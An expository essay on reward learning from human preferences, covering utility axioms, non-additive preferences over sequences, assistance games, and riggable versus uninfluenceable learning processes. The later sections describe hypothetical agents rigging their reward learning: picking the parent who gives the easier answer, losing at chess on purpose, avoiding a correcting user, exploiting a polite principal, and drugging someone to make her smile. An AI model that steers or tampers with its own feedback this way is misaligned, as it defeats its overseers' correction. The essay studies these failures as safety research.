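An assistant can seldom be sure what its actions will lead to, so it needs to know how the principal ranks both histories and gambles over them. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function can represent a ranking of gambles. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) restates their four conditions in terms of histories. Here A ≽ B means that the principal likes gamble A at least as much as gamble B, and pA + (1 − p)C is a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

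- Completeness: for any A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both).
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Independence: A ≽ B if and only if pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

If a person's preferences meet all four conditions, that person ranks gambles by the expected value of some utility function u, which is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

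Under independence, a person who prefers tea to coffee must also prefer a coin flip between tea and water to one between coffee and water, whatever the odds of getting water, as long as they are the same in both flips. Bowling and colleagues show that some ordinary-looking goals violate this requirement. Suppose a principal wants the tastiest dinners she can get for an average of no more than £10. Dinner A costs £10 and scores 1 for taste, B costs £12 and scores 3, and C costs £8 and scores 0. She prefers A to B because B is over the limit. But a fair coin flip between A and C averages £9 and scores 0.5, while one between B and C averages £10 and scores 1.5, so she prefers the gamble with B.

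### From one utility to many rewards

None of the four conditions involves time. They assign a number to each complete history, but that number doesn't have to be a sum of values from individual time steps.

Reinforcement-learning researchers often go further and accept what Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* takes issue with this: *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the hypothesis has ruled out goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. Bowling and colleagues ask what else it rules out. If reward may depend on the whole past, the answer is nothing beyond the four conditions. When step t follows history h, pay out the change in utility:

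r(t; h) = u(h, then t) − u(h)

These rewards add up to the utility of the full history because the intermediate terms cancel. But computing them requires remembering the whole history, whereas reward in the standard model depends only on the current step.

For rewards of that kind Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Let t·A stand for step t followed by gamble A, and ~ for "exactly as good as". For each step t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

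1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·A) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · B ~ 1/(1 + γ(t)) · (t·B) + γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) · A

When γ(t) = 1 and a fair coin decides between two futures, the person doesn't mind which future has step t added before it.

The step rewards follow in two lines. Let B be the empty history, with utility 0, and let A be any history h. Taking utilities of both sides and multiplying by 1 + γ(t) gives u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), and if we call u(t) the reward r(t), this is

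u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Applying the formula to each step of h in turn expresses u as a discounted sum. Conversely, every such sum satisfies the fifth condition, so the five conditions together are necessary and sufficient for the hypothesis.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, use a condition that is easier to check against one's own preferences. They call preferences memoryless if A ≽ B exactly when t·A ≽ t·B, so the person ranks what comes next in the same order whatever has just happened. Bowling and colleagues prove that this leads to the same formula, except that γ(t) may be larger than 1. In either version the discount can differ from step to step, whereas the standard model uses one γ for every step. Bowling and colleagues credit Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, with the argument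 that a fixed discount cannot capture every preference we might consider rational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh warn that inverse reinforcement learning may give poor results unless the person's preferences have the additive form.

Economists had reached discounted sums much earlier. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered someone choosing between endless programmes of consumption without risk, and showed that simple conditions on her choices imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired some technical faults in his analysis and stated its two main conditions as follows. Here a, b, c and d are what she consumes in single periods, and x and y are whole programmes for the periods after that.

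- Initial-tradeoff independence: (a, b, x) ≽ (c, d, x) if and only if (a, b, y) ≽ (c, d, y).
- Stationarity: (a, x) ≽ (a, y) if and only if x ≽ y.

Under the first condition, the principal's tradeoffs between today and tomorrow don't depend on what comes later. Under the second, stationarity, she can drop a first period that the programmes share and move everything else forward without changing her ranking. Along with some technical conditions (for instance, that the very distant future hardly matters), these hold exactly when she ranks programmes by a discounted sum with a single discount factor. Stationarity is the memoryless condition applied to outcomes without risk, and Epstein (1983) later extended it to gambles.

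### Pasta after pasta

Suppose a principal values pasta at 3 and curry at 2, but either is worth 2 less if she ate it the day before. The table gives the utility of each pair of dinners, without discounting.

| First dinner | Then pasta | Then curry |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 3 + 1 = 4 | 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Curry | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

After pasta she would rather have curry, and after curry she would rather have pasta, so her preferences aren't memoryless. No reward per dish can produce these utilities, even if the rewards differ between the two days. If utility were a reward for the first dinner plus a reward for the second, pasta twice and curry twice would together be worth as much as the two mixed pairs. But they total 6, while the mixed pairs total 10.

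She still meets all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, because she ranks gambles by their expected utility. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, explain that the independence axiom concerns outcomes that exclude one another, whereas additivity over time concerns outcomes that all happen to the same person. If a coin toss gives her tea on heads and water on tails, she never gets both. In their example of additivity, someone's choice between an Italian and a Thai restaurant tonight shouldn't depend on whether she had Italian last night. Neither of the economists most responsible for the additive model defended this assumption. Paul Samuelson, who introduced the model in 1937, later remarked that the wine he drank yesterday would affect how he traded wine against milk today, and Koopmans conceded that the assumption was not very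 realistic.

An assistant that gives each dish a single reward will misread her. It sees her alternate, eating each dish about half the time, and infers that she likes them equally. It then has no reason to prefer one week of dinners to another, even though a week that alternates and starts with pasta is worth 18 to her and seven curries in a row are worth 2.

People's preferences also violate additivity. In *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, Loewenstein and Prelec (1993) asked 95 Harvard undergraduates to choose between free dinners at a fancy French restaurant and a local Greek one. Of the 82 who preferred the French dinner, 80% wanted it in one month rather than two. But when these students were offered both dinners, one each month, 57% chose to have the French dinner second, so at least 37% gave both answers. An additive model can't fit both, because the first answer implies that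 next month counts for more than the month after and the second implies the opposite.

Some of this comes from how the question is worded. Loewenstein and Prelec found the same pattern when they replaced the Greek dinner with dinner at home. Most of the students would have eaten at home anyway, so the second question mostly reminded them that they were choosing a sequence. An assistant would learn a different reward function from each wording.

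Bowling and colleagues answer the general objection that people are irrational by separating goals from behaviour. A person may have goals that fit the conditions and still pursue them badly. This accounts for slips, but it is less convincing for preferences about sequences, because Frederick and colleagues observe that people who depart from the additive model generally don't think they made a mistake. An assistant that treated a wish for variety, or for saving the best until last, as noise around an additive reward would be correcting people against their wishes.

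### Putting yesterday into the state

The usual fix is to keep adding up rewards but include the relevant history in the state. If today's state includes yesterday's dinner, pasta earns 1 after pasta and 3 otherwise, and curry earns 0 after curry and 2 otherwise. These rewards depend only on the current state and action, and they add up to the right total for every sequence. This also works for some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues consider someone who dislikes variation in her total reward. She first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses between a further 0 and 1. If she dislikes variation enough, she chooses 1 after receiving 0 and 0 after receiving 1. A reward for the second step can produce these choices, but only if it also depends on what happened in the first.

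Adding memory to the state increases the number of rewards the learner has to infer. With ten dishes and no memory, there are 10. If the state includes yesterday's dinner there are 100, and if it includes the past seven dinners there are 100 million. Someone who lives to eighty eats fewer than 30,000 dinners, so nearly all of those combinations will never occur. Bowling and colleagues give an efficient procedure for building a reward function from a person's preferences, but its running time grows slightly faster than the number of combinations of observation and action. Their procedure can also query any combination it needs, whereas an assistant that learns from behaviour has to wait for combinations to occur.

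A modeller can reduce the number of values to learn by assuming something about how the past affects utility. If every repeat lowers utility by the same amount, ten dishes need only eleven numbers, one for each dish and one for the repeat penalty. But somebody has to think of that assumption, and it may well be wrong. An assistant whose state records only yesterday's dinner will still misread a person who is tired of pasta because she had it for lunch.

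In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer can keep track of the past events that rewards depend on, so the agent doesn't have to. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent does and sends it rewards she has already worked out. An assistant that has to infer the reward function can't rely on this, because it must itself represent whatever the principal's judgements depend on.

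Additivity helps a learner only to the extent that the state leaves out some of the history. If the repair is extended until the state contains the entire history, any utility function is a sum of step rewards, by the cancelling argument above, so the assumption rules nothing out. No state then occurs twice, so without some further assumption nothing the assistant learns on Monday applies to Tuesday.

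### Three ways for θ to behave over time

The second claim, constancy, can fail in two ways, so there are three cases. In the formulas, a stands for everything the principal and the assistant have done so far.

- Constant: the principal wants tea every day.
  θₜ = θ for every t
- Scheduled: she wants tea in winter and iced coffee in summer, whatever anyone serves her.
  θₜ varies, but P(θₜ | do(a)) = P(θₜ)
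- Responsive: she starts to want coffee because the assistant keeps making it.
  P(θₜ | do(a)) depends on a

Scheduled changes make old evidence less informative. Suppose the principal's preference between tea and coffee flips with probability 10% each night. Without new evidence, an assistant that is 95% sure tonight that she prefers tea should be 86% sure tomorrow and 55% sure after ten days. An assistant that assumes a constant θ would stay at 95%.

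A person's ranking of two rewards can also change as they get closer, even if what she enjoys stays the same. Many people say they would take $110 in 31 days over $100 in 30 days, but $100 now over $110 tomorrow. Researchers have found such reversals in pigeons too. These reversals violate stationarity, which Bleichrodt and colleagues call the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model. If a person still has the same preference for immediate money on day 30, she will reverse the choice she made a month earlier. Frederick and colleagues point out that the studies asked people both questions in the same sitting, so researchers only inferred the later change of mind.

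Whether a case counts as a responsive θ or a failure of additivity depends partly on how we describe the person. We could say that the diner's θ changes every evening in response to what she ate, or that she has one fixed utility function over sequences of dinners. Frederick and colleagues favour the second description for habits, which they think are best understood as the past affecting the value of present consumption. The second description suits dinners because few people would object to adding up her enjoyment across evenings. It is harder to apply to someone whose values have changed, since a fixed function over her whole life would have to weigh her earlier values against her later ones, and how to do that is a separate problem.

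### Assisting someone whose preferences change on schedule

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues study a game of T rounds. In round t, the principal sees her current preference θₜ and acts. The assistant sees her action, but not θₜ, and replies with an action of its own. Both then receive a reward between 0 and 1, which the assistant sees. The principal's policy, πᴴ, assigns an action to each preference, and the assistant's policy, πᴬ, assigns a reply to each of her actions. Together the policies work like a code that she uses to signal what she wants and the assistant uses to interpret her.

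Ananthakrishnan and colleagues measure success by assistance regret. For a number α between 0 and 1, it is

Regret = α · max Σ r(πᴴ, πᴬ; θₜ) − Σ r(πₜᴴ, πₜᴬ; θₜ)

Both sums run over all T rounds. The maximum is over fixed pairs of policies, so the first term is α times what the best single code, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. The second term is what the players earned with the policies they used in each round. The code has to stay useful from round to round, and the best fixed code does so even when the principal's preferences change, because her signal depends on what she currently wants.

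The 63% guarantee mentioned earlier, for preferences that nature (an imaginary player that supplies them) fixes before play, is the case α = 1 − 1/e. Regret at that level grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The 63% figure arises because the principal may have more preferences than actions with which to signal them, so the players have to pick a limited set of replies that serves as many preferences as possible. This task includes the maximum coverage problem, in which one chooses k sets to cover as many elements as possible, and guaranteeing a fraction better than 1 − 1/e of the optimum for that problem is NP-hard. Trying every code is impractical even in small games, since ten preferences and five actions for each player allow about 30 billion codes.

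The two players also have to find the code without discussing it. In the algorithms, the principal changes her part rarely and the assistant adapts quickly. If they agree beforehand on a dictionary that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the assistant, she can communicate a new policy instead of waiting for the assistant to discover it, and regret grows only at about √T. No algorithm can improve on that rate, apart from logarithmic factors.

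Over 10,000 rounds, T^(3/4) averages 0.1 per round and √T averages 0.01, but the bounds also contain factors for the number of actions. If each player has five actions and the unstated constant is 1, the first bound exceeds the total available reward until the game has lasted more than 200 billion rounds, and the second does so until just under 100 million. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues say that the dependence on the number of actions may be loose, as worst-case bounds often are. Even so, these results describe how regret scales and can't be used to predict how quickly a person and an assistant would come to understand each other.

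The assistant's role in the scheme is fairly undemanding, since any algorithm that tracks a changing target well enough will work. The principal's role is less realistic, because she has to run a planning algorithm on the record of her past preferences and follow its advice. The game also keeps the assumption that utility is additive, so nothing carries over from one round's reward to the next. It can represent a person who wants curry today, but it can't represent her getting less out of it because she had it yesterday, unless her preference responds to what she ate.

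### When preferences respond

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues then let nature choose each preference after watching the earlier rounds, and prove that no learning algorithm can keep regret small in every such game, however much computing power it has. In the smallest case, the principal wants tea, coffee or water, and can only ring a bell once or twice. The assistant earns 1 for both of them by bringing the right drink, and 0 otherwise. The argument has four steps:

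1. Over T rounds, at least one of the three drinks is wanted in no more than T/3 of them. A code that gives up on that drink and uses the two signals for the other two is right in at least 2T/3 rounds. So the best code in hindsight earns at least 2T/3.

2. In any round, the chance that the assistant brings the drink θ when she wants it is the sum, over the two signals, of
   P(she signals that way for θ | history) × P(the assistant answers that signal with θ | history).

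3. For some drink, this chance is at most 1/2. Suppose it is above 1/2 for tea and for coffee. Then there must be a signal that the assistant answers with tea more than half the time, and one that it answers with coffee more than half the time. They can't be the same signal, so both signals are taken. The assistant therefore answers either of them with water less than half the time, and water gets through less than half the time.

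4. In every round, nature picks a drink that gets through at most half the time. The players expect to earn at most T/2, so their regret (with α = 1) is at least 2T/3 − T/2 = T/6.

The second step multiplies two probabilities, which is valid only if the two players' policies are independent given the history. Their policies may be strongly correlated overall, because both players have seen the same rounds. But nature has seen those rounds too, and once we condition on them, the players have no correlation left to exploit.

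The players would do better if they shared a source of random numbers that nature couldn't see. Each round they could use it to pick one of three codes, each of which fails for a different drink. Whatever nature chose, the assistant would bring the right drink with probability 2/3, and the players would expect to earn 2T/3. If they picked from the same three codes separately, mismatched codes could lower their success rate to 1/3.

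T/6 is a gap in exact regret. With three drinks, it doesn't rule out the weaker guarantee that holds for scheduled preferences, which is about 63% of what the best code earns, because 63% of 2T/3 is 0.42T, less than T/2. With five drinks and four signals, the best code earns at least 4T/5, and by the same argument the players still earn at most T/2. Since 63% of 4T/5 is slightly more than T/2, the weaker guarantee also fails for responsive preferences. The argument requires more preferences than signals. In the three-drink case, if the principal could ring the bell a third time, the players could agree in advance on a perfect code, and nature could not make it fail.

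The main limit of the proof is that it treats nature as an adversary that knows both players' algorithms and always picks the preference they are least prepared for. People's preferences respond to what happens to them, but not in order to defeat whoever is helping. The diner who wants curry after pasta is an example, and an assistant could learn her rule within a few weeks. The proof does not show how well an assistant can do when preferences respond in some regular way, as they do with habit or boredom.

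Responsive preferences also change what regret measures. The first term in the definition evaluates other codes using the preferences that actually occurred, even though the principal might have developed different preferences under another code. Suppose an assistant makes only coffee until the principal wants only coffee. From then on, it earns full reward in every round and its regret stops growing, just as if it had learned a taste she had all along.

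## Learning that the learner's own actions cannot steer

An assistant may be able to influence what it learns about a principal's preferences without changing them. It can choose when to ask her, how to word the question, or whom to ask instead. If its score depends on the reward function it ends up learning, it has a reason to steer towards one that is easy to satisfy.

Developers can avoid the problem by learning the reward function before they let the system act. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models an agent that optimises a proxy reward, such as a neural network fitted to recorded choices, and assumes that the proxy is independent of the agent's environment given the true reward. The proxy may be wrong, but the agent cannot interfere with the learning because it has already ended. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues,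 2020) considers an assistant that must learn the reward function while acting on it.

### Reward functions that depend on the history

In their model, the assistant takes n actions and receives an observation after each, which gives a complete history h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₙoₙ. Its policy π selects the actions, and the environment μ produces the observations. The environment covers everything outside the assistant, including how people would answer its questions. The assistant doesn't know μ but has a prior ξ over the possible environments. A reward function R assigns a number to each complete history, so it plays the role of the utility functions in earlier sections.

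A learning process ρ is a rule that turns any complete history into a probability distribution over reward functions, written P(R | h, ρ). This definition is very broad. "Ask the principal and believe her" is a learning process, and so is "write down a reward function and adopt it". The assistant chooses the policy with the highest value

V(π) = Σ P(h | π, ξ) · Σ P(R | h, ρ) · R(h)

where the first sum runs over complete histories and the second over reward functions. Each history is scored by the reward functions that the same history has selected. If we draw this as a causal graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, the policy and the environment both point to the history, the history points to R, and the history and R together point to the final score. The policy can therefore raise the score either by bringing about better results or by changing R.

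A process is uninfluenceable if we can redraw the graph so that the arrow into R comes from the environment rather than the history. Formally, there must be a rule η that gives a distribution over reward functions for each environment, such that for every R and h

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h, ξ), with the sum running over every environment μ.

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the assistant is in.

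A process is unriggable if the assistant can't change the average reward function it expects to end up with. Let e(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions after history h, weighted by P(R | h, ρ). For every partial history hₘ, the sum

Σ P(h | hₘ, π, ξ) · e(h)

must be the same for every policy π.

*Learning and manipulating learning*, an online introduction to the paper, explains this as conservation of expected evidence, which says that a reasoner can't expect future evidence to move its beliefs in a particular direction on average. Suppose someone has tossed a coin, and heads selects one reward function and tails another. An assistant that looks at the coin will become certain of one reward function, and is equally likely to become certain of either. If it doesn't look, it stays at 50–50. Looking is allowed because the average is the same in both cases, but turning the coin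 to heads is not, because that changes the average.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. If R depends only on the environment, the assistant's later beliefs about the environment, averaged over everything it might observe, equal its present beliefs, whatever policy it follows.

### The child who asks a parent

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and takes the answer as final. Being a banker is easier, so the banker reward function gives 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The child's rule for responding to answers is the same in each row of the table, and only its beliefs about its parents differ.

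| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, on either career with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent, and each is equally likely to be either career | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

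If the parents agree, the right career is already settled, and asking either of them reveals it. If the child knows that they disagree, it can choose its reward function by choosing which parent to ask, so it asks the mother and gets a reward of 10 instead of 1.

The process is influenceable when the parents answer independently, though this is less obvious because the chances are the same as when the parents agree. Suppose it were uninfluenceable, and consider the world in which the mother would say banker and the father doctor. A child who hears "banker" from the mother becomes certain of banker while still thinking it may be in that world, so banker must be the right career there. By the same reasoning, if the child hears "doctor" from the father instead, doctor must be the right career there. Both can't be right, so the choice of parent decides the career in that world, even though it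 doesn't change the chances averaged over all four possible worlds.

In a comment on Armstrong's *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (2020), Ryan Carey guesses that the distinction between uninfluenceable and unriggable processes is like one drawn in studies of medical treatments. In an uninfluenceable process, the assistant's decision has no effect on the reward function in any individual case. In an unriggable process, the average effect is zero, but individual effects can be large if they cancel out.

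It is easy to misjudge which learning processes are safe from manipulation. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and meets two guards, one of whom always lies. If the AI immediately asks one at random and takes his answer as the truth, it may well learn the wrong thing, but it can't manipulate the process. A more careful AI might first work out which guard is honest, and adopt his answer once it is sure. The AI can manipulate this process, even though it sounds better. If it suspects that the honest guard will say "cake", and death is easier to arrange, it can avoid ever becoming sure who is honest, or force the honest guard to say "death".

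### Losing at chess on purpose

Armstrong and colleagues show with another example that an unriggable process can still go badly wrong. A coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to get a reward of 1 if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can take an action that swaps the two reward functions but not the pieces, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, it is equally likely to be rewarded for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. The agent takes the action because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

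Unriggability keeps the average reward function fixed, but the agent's value also depends on which reward function goes with which history. Swapping reverses this pairing without changing the average, so the agent gets the reward function for a white win exactly when it is playing black.

The paper also proves a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one that has the same average reward function after every history, provided we allow a large enough set of environments. Write R_B for the banker reward function and R_D for the doctor one. For the child whose parents answer independently, the construction gives these true reward functions:

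- If both parents would say banker: 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D, which is worth 14.5.
- If both would say doctor: 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B, which is worth −3.5.
- If they would disagree: 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D, which is worth 5.5.

If the mother says "banker", the child is equally likely to be in a world worth 14.5 or one worth 5.5, and the average is 10, as before. If she says "doctor", the average of −3.5 and 5.5 is 1, as before.

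Redescribing the chess process through this equivalence would not stop the agent from losing on purpose, because two processes with the same averages have the same optimal behaviour. The construction also uses reward functions that nobody proposed, such as one that penalises the child for succeeding as a doctor. How good an uninfluenceable process is therefore depends on the facts and reward functions it connects.

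### Choosing a sure loss

A worse fault of riggable processes is that they can lead a learner to choose an action that is worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father will say "doctor", and asking the mother now lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. Asking the mother is worth 9 by the banker standard and 0 by the doctor standard. Asking the father is worth 10 and 1, so it is better by both standards. But the child will be scored as a banker if it asks the mother and as a doctor if it asks the father, so it compares 9 with 1 and asks the mother.

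Armstrong and colleagues prove that if the learning process is unriggable, an optimal policy never accepts a sure loss on all the reward functions. They also prove that every riggable process has a relabelling of the reward functions under which the optimal policy does accept such a loss. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another in a way that preserves mixtures, so an even mixture of two reward functions becomes an even mixture of their replacements. One example is subtracting 1 from both reward functions whenever the child asks its mother.

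So a riggable process need not cause a sure loss with the reward functions it actually has. In the original career example, asking the mother causes no loss. But the process's safety then depends on which reward functions are involved, and a designer who doesn't yet know the right one will have trouble checking that.

### The experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested these predictions in a small grid. The learner starts with money one square to the north, a stethoscope one square to the south, its father one square to the west and its mother two squares to the east. Taking the money earns 10 under the banker reward function, and taking the stethoscope earns 1 under the doctor reward function. Each step reduces the reward by 0.1. The first parent the learner reaches determines its reward function, and if it asks neither, it gives each reward function a weight of one half.

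They compared this standard learner with one that tries to do whatever the mother would say if asked, and they took her answer as correct. They trained both with Q-learning, which estimates Q-values by trial and error, and repeated the training 1,000 times for each set of beliefs. The table gives the true reward of each learner's optimal policy.

| Parents' answers | What the standard learner does | Its true reward | True reward of the other learner |
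|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and obeys him | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Known to agree | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard learner already knows what its mother will say, but its reward function doesn't become the banker one until she says it. The learner therefore takes four extra steps to ask her. Going straight to the money would be better under either reward function, so this is a sure loss of the kind in the theorem.

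In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, so it avoids both parents. It still weights the two careers equally, so it scores itself 4.9 for taking the money (half of 10, minus a 0.1 penalty for the step). Its true reward is only the penalty, −0.1.

When the answers are independent, the father is attractive only because he is nearer. The learner expects to score 5.2 by following his advice, but he disagrees with the mother in half the cases, where it earns −0.3, so its average is 2.45. This comparison depends on the researchers' decision to treat the mother as correct. If they had chosen the father, the standard learner's policy would have been the right one. The first two results don't depend on that decision in the same way, because the pointless question is wasteful whichever career is right, and taking the money is wrong by either parent's answer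 when both would say doctor.

### What the principal would have said

The better learner in these experiments uses a counterfactual process, which Armstrong and colleagues explain with an envelope. An assistant told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can't change what is inside. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the reward function itself. If it is told to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the assistant on, it can still write something, but doing so tells it nothing about what those contents would have been.

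The same device makes any learning process uninfluenceable. We choose a baseline policy π₀, and for each environment work out which reward functions the original process would have produced if the assistant had followed it:

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) · P(R | h, ρ), with the sum running over complete histories h.

The assistant can then follow any policy. Its actions may help it learn more about μ, but they don't affect what would have happened under π₀.

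Someone has to choose the baseline, and the choice can decide the result. If the child's parents disagree, the child becomes a banker when the baseline is to ask the mother and a doctor when it is to ask the father. The uninfluenceability theorem applies equally to both baselines.

A counterfactual assistant may also ignore real corrections. Suppose the baseline is to stand still in the kitchen, and the principal corrects the assistant after it breaks her favourite mug. She wouldn't have made that correction if the assistant had stood still, so the assistant may disregard it. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) raise this problem in general terms in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They add that the assistant can learn what would have happened only if the processes that produce feedback work the same way in the real and imagined cases, and that the calculation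 can be computationally demanding.

Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, since each modification is another event in the history and the assistant may be able to provoke or prevent it. To avoid this, designers would have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". This requirement is awkward because people want to correct an assistant at run time precisely when they failed to think of everything in advance.

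### Diagrams of feedback tampering

Everitt and colleagues study the same conflict with causal influence diagrams, which are causal graphs with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. Dotted arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it decides. The agent can have an instrumental goal of influencing a variable only if a path of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that variable, to a reward. The diagrams can rule out such goals but can't prove that they exist, because an arrow only means that one thing may affect another.

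The main variable is the implemented reward function, the program that scores the agent at a given moment and that the user can update. A standard reinforcement-learning agent's action can affect the next version of this program and, through it, the agent's later rewards. The agent may therefore have an incentive to influence the updates, which is called feedback tampering.

In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the program initially rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. Walking past the user corrects the program, and stepping on either of two tiles reverses the sign of one of the rewards. The table shows what an optimal agent does under five designs.

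| What the agent maximises | What it does |
|---|---|
| Rewards from whichever program is running at the time | Makes both rewards positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Rewards under today's program, allowing for the effect of later updates on its behaviour | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Rewards under today's program, as if no update would affect its behaviour | Neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and gathers diamonds |
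| The user's intended reward, inferred from her data | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then gathers diamonds |
| Rewards under the program she would have installed if the agent had gone straight to her and stayed | Predicts that she would reward diamonds, and gathers them |

The last two designs use uninfluenceable learning. Everitt and colleagues call a process uninfluenceable if its expected output doesn't depend on the agent's actions, which is closer to what Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable. The chess example shows why the difference matters. Armstrong and colleagues confirm that both designs also meet their own, stronger definition of uninfluenceable.

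Under either design, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for the user's feedback is to make it more informative. This result assumes that the feedback affects the world only through the agent, that it carries no information about how the world works, and that rewards don't depend on it directly. Even then, the goal can lead to harm. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates the user to learn more about her preferences.

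They also propose a compromise that allows correction at run time. The agent learns by an uninfluenceable process, but plans as if that process will never change, like the agent in the third row of the table. It therefore has no reason to prevent or provoke a change. If the learning goes wrong, the user can replace the process with a fixed reward function. However, the agent also won't protect its learning process from accidents.

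*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) treats the reward signal as evidence about a utility function. It removes the incentive to interfere with the signal by using the agent's own beliefs to define which actions are allowed. *MONA* (2025) applies the diagram criterion to a training method in which the agent optimises only the immediate step, while an overseer's approval accounts for longer-term consequences. An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent has an incentive to control present and future states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. It therefore gains nothing by tampering now with feedback it will receive later, though it can still gain by misleading the overseer about the present step.

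### Why assistance games are safe from rigging, given the right model

The assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is an example of learning the intended reward directly. We can treat θ as part of the environment μ, since θ helps determine what the principal will do. The rule η then assigns each environment the reward function for its θ, and the assistant's belief has the form that the definition of uninfluenceable requires.

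The assistant's expected posterior can't be moved either. For any policy π,

Σ P(h | π) · P(θ | h) = Σ P(θ, h | π) = P(θ | π) = P(θ)

where the sums run over complete histories. The first step uses the definition of conditional probability, and the assistant's own choices add no information about θ beyond what is in the history. The last step holds because θ is drawn before the assistant does anything.

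In the earlier tea-and-coffee example, seeing one choice moves the assistant's belief that she prefers tea from 50% to either 73% or 27%. The assistant considers the two outcomes equally likely, so its average belief afterwards is 50%, the same as if it had offered her nothing.

This proof uses the assistant's own probabilities. Suppose the assistant hands the principal a cup of tea and asks whether that is what she wanted, and she is so polite that she says yes nine times out of ten whatever she prefers. An assistant with a correct model knows that her answer is uninformative, so its probability that she prefers tea stays at 50%. An assistant that treats her yes as an ordinary choice of tea moves to 73% after a yes and 27% after a no. Given how often she says yes, its belief averages 68% after one question. If it asks ten times and gets nine yeses, it will be more than 99.9% sure that she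 prefers tea.

Whether the assistant has an incentive to exploit the principal's politeness depends on how it predicts her answers. If it predicts them with the same wrong model it uses to interpret them, it expects yes and no equally often, so it will be misled without having planned to be. An assistant is more worrying if it has learned from experience that people usually say yes but still interprets each yes as an ordinary choice. It can foresee that asking in this way will make it confident that she wants tea, and if tea is easier to make well, it has a reason to keep asking.

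A consistent Bayesian would not combine two models like this, but a real system might. The assistant can learn from data to predict the answers, but Everitt and colleagues point out that it can't learn how they depend on θ, because it never observes θ, so the designer has to specify that dependence. *Learning and manipulating learning* warns that mixing Bayesian updating with function approximation (such as neural networks) may produce an exploitable process. Everitt and colleagues also note that the Boltzmann model poorly describes feedback the assistant has tampered with, which need not look even approximately rational.

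A wrong model of the learner can make steering possible without any deception. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies a predictor that estimates a person's reward function at each step, only by watching her while she is still learning how to get what she wants. An assistant that also decides what she gets to try could influence its own estimate. If it serves only coffee in her first week, she may order coffee in the second because she hasn't tried the tea. If the assistant assumes she has already compared the two, it will take her order as evidence that she prefers coffee.

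A correct model would have to account for politeness, inexperience and everything else that affects her answers. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* concludes that the assistant needs a joint prior over her possible reward functions and policies, which contains essentially the same normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be learned from observation. The guarantee against rigging therefore depends on these assumptions, which are the hardest part of the model to check.

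Even a correct guarantee covers only which reward function the assistant adopts. A reader's comment under *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an assistant that is certain, whatever happens, that its reward is how much the principal smiles. Nothing it does can change that reward function, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the assistant's best policy may be to inject her with a drug that makes her smile. The reader concludes that models of reward learning need to separate the principal's state of mind from the rest of the environment. The example is consistent with the theorems, because the assistant manipulates the principal to satisfy a reward function that was wrong from the start, without steering its own learning.

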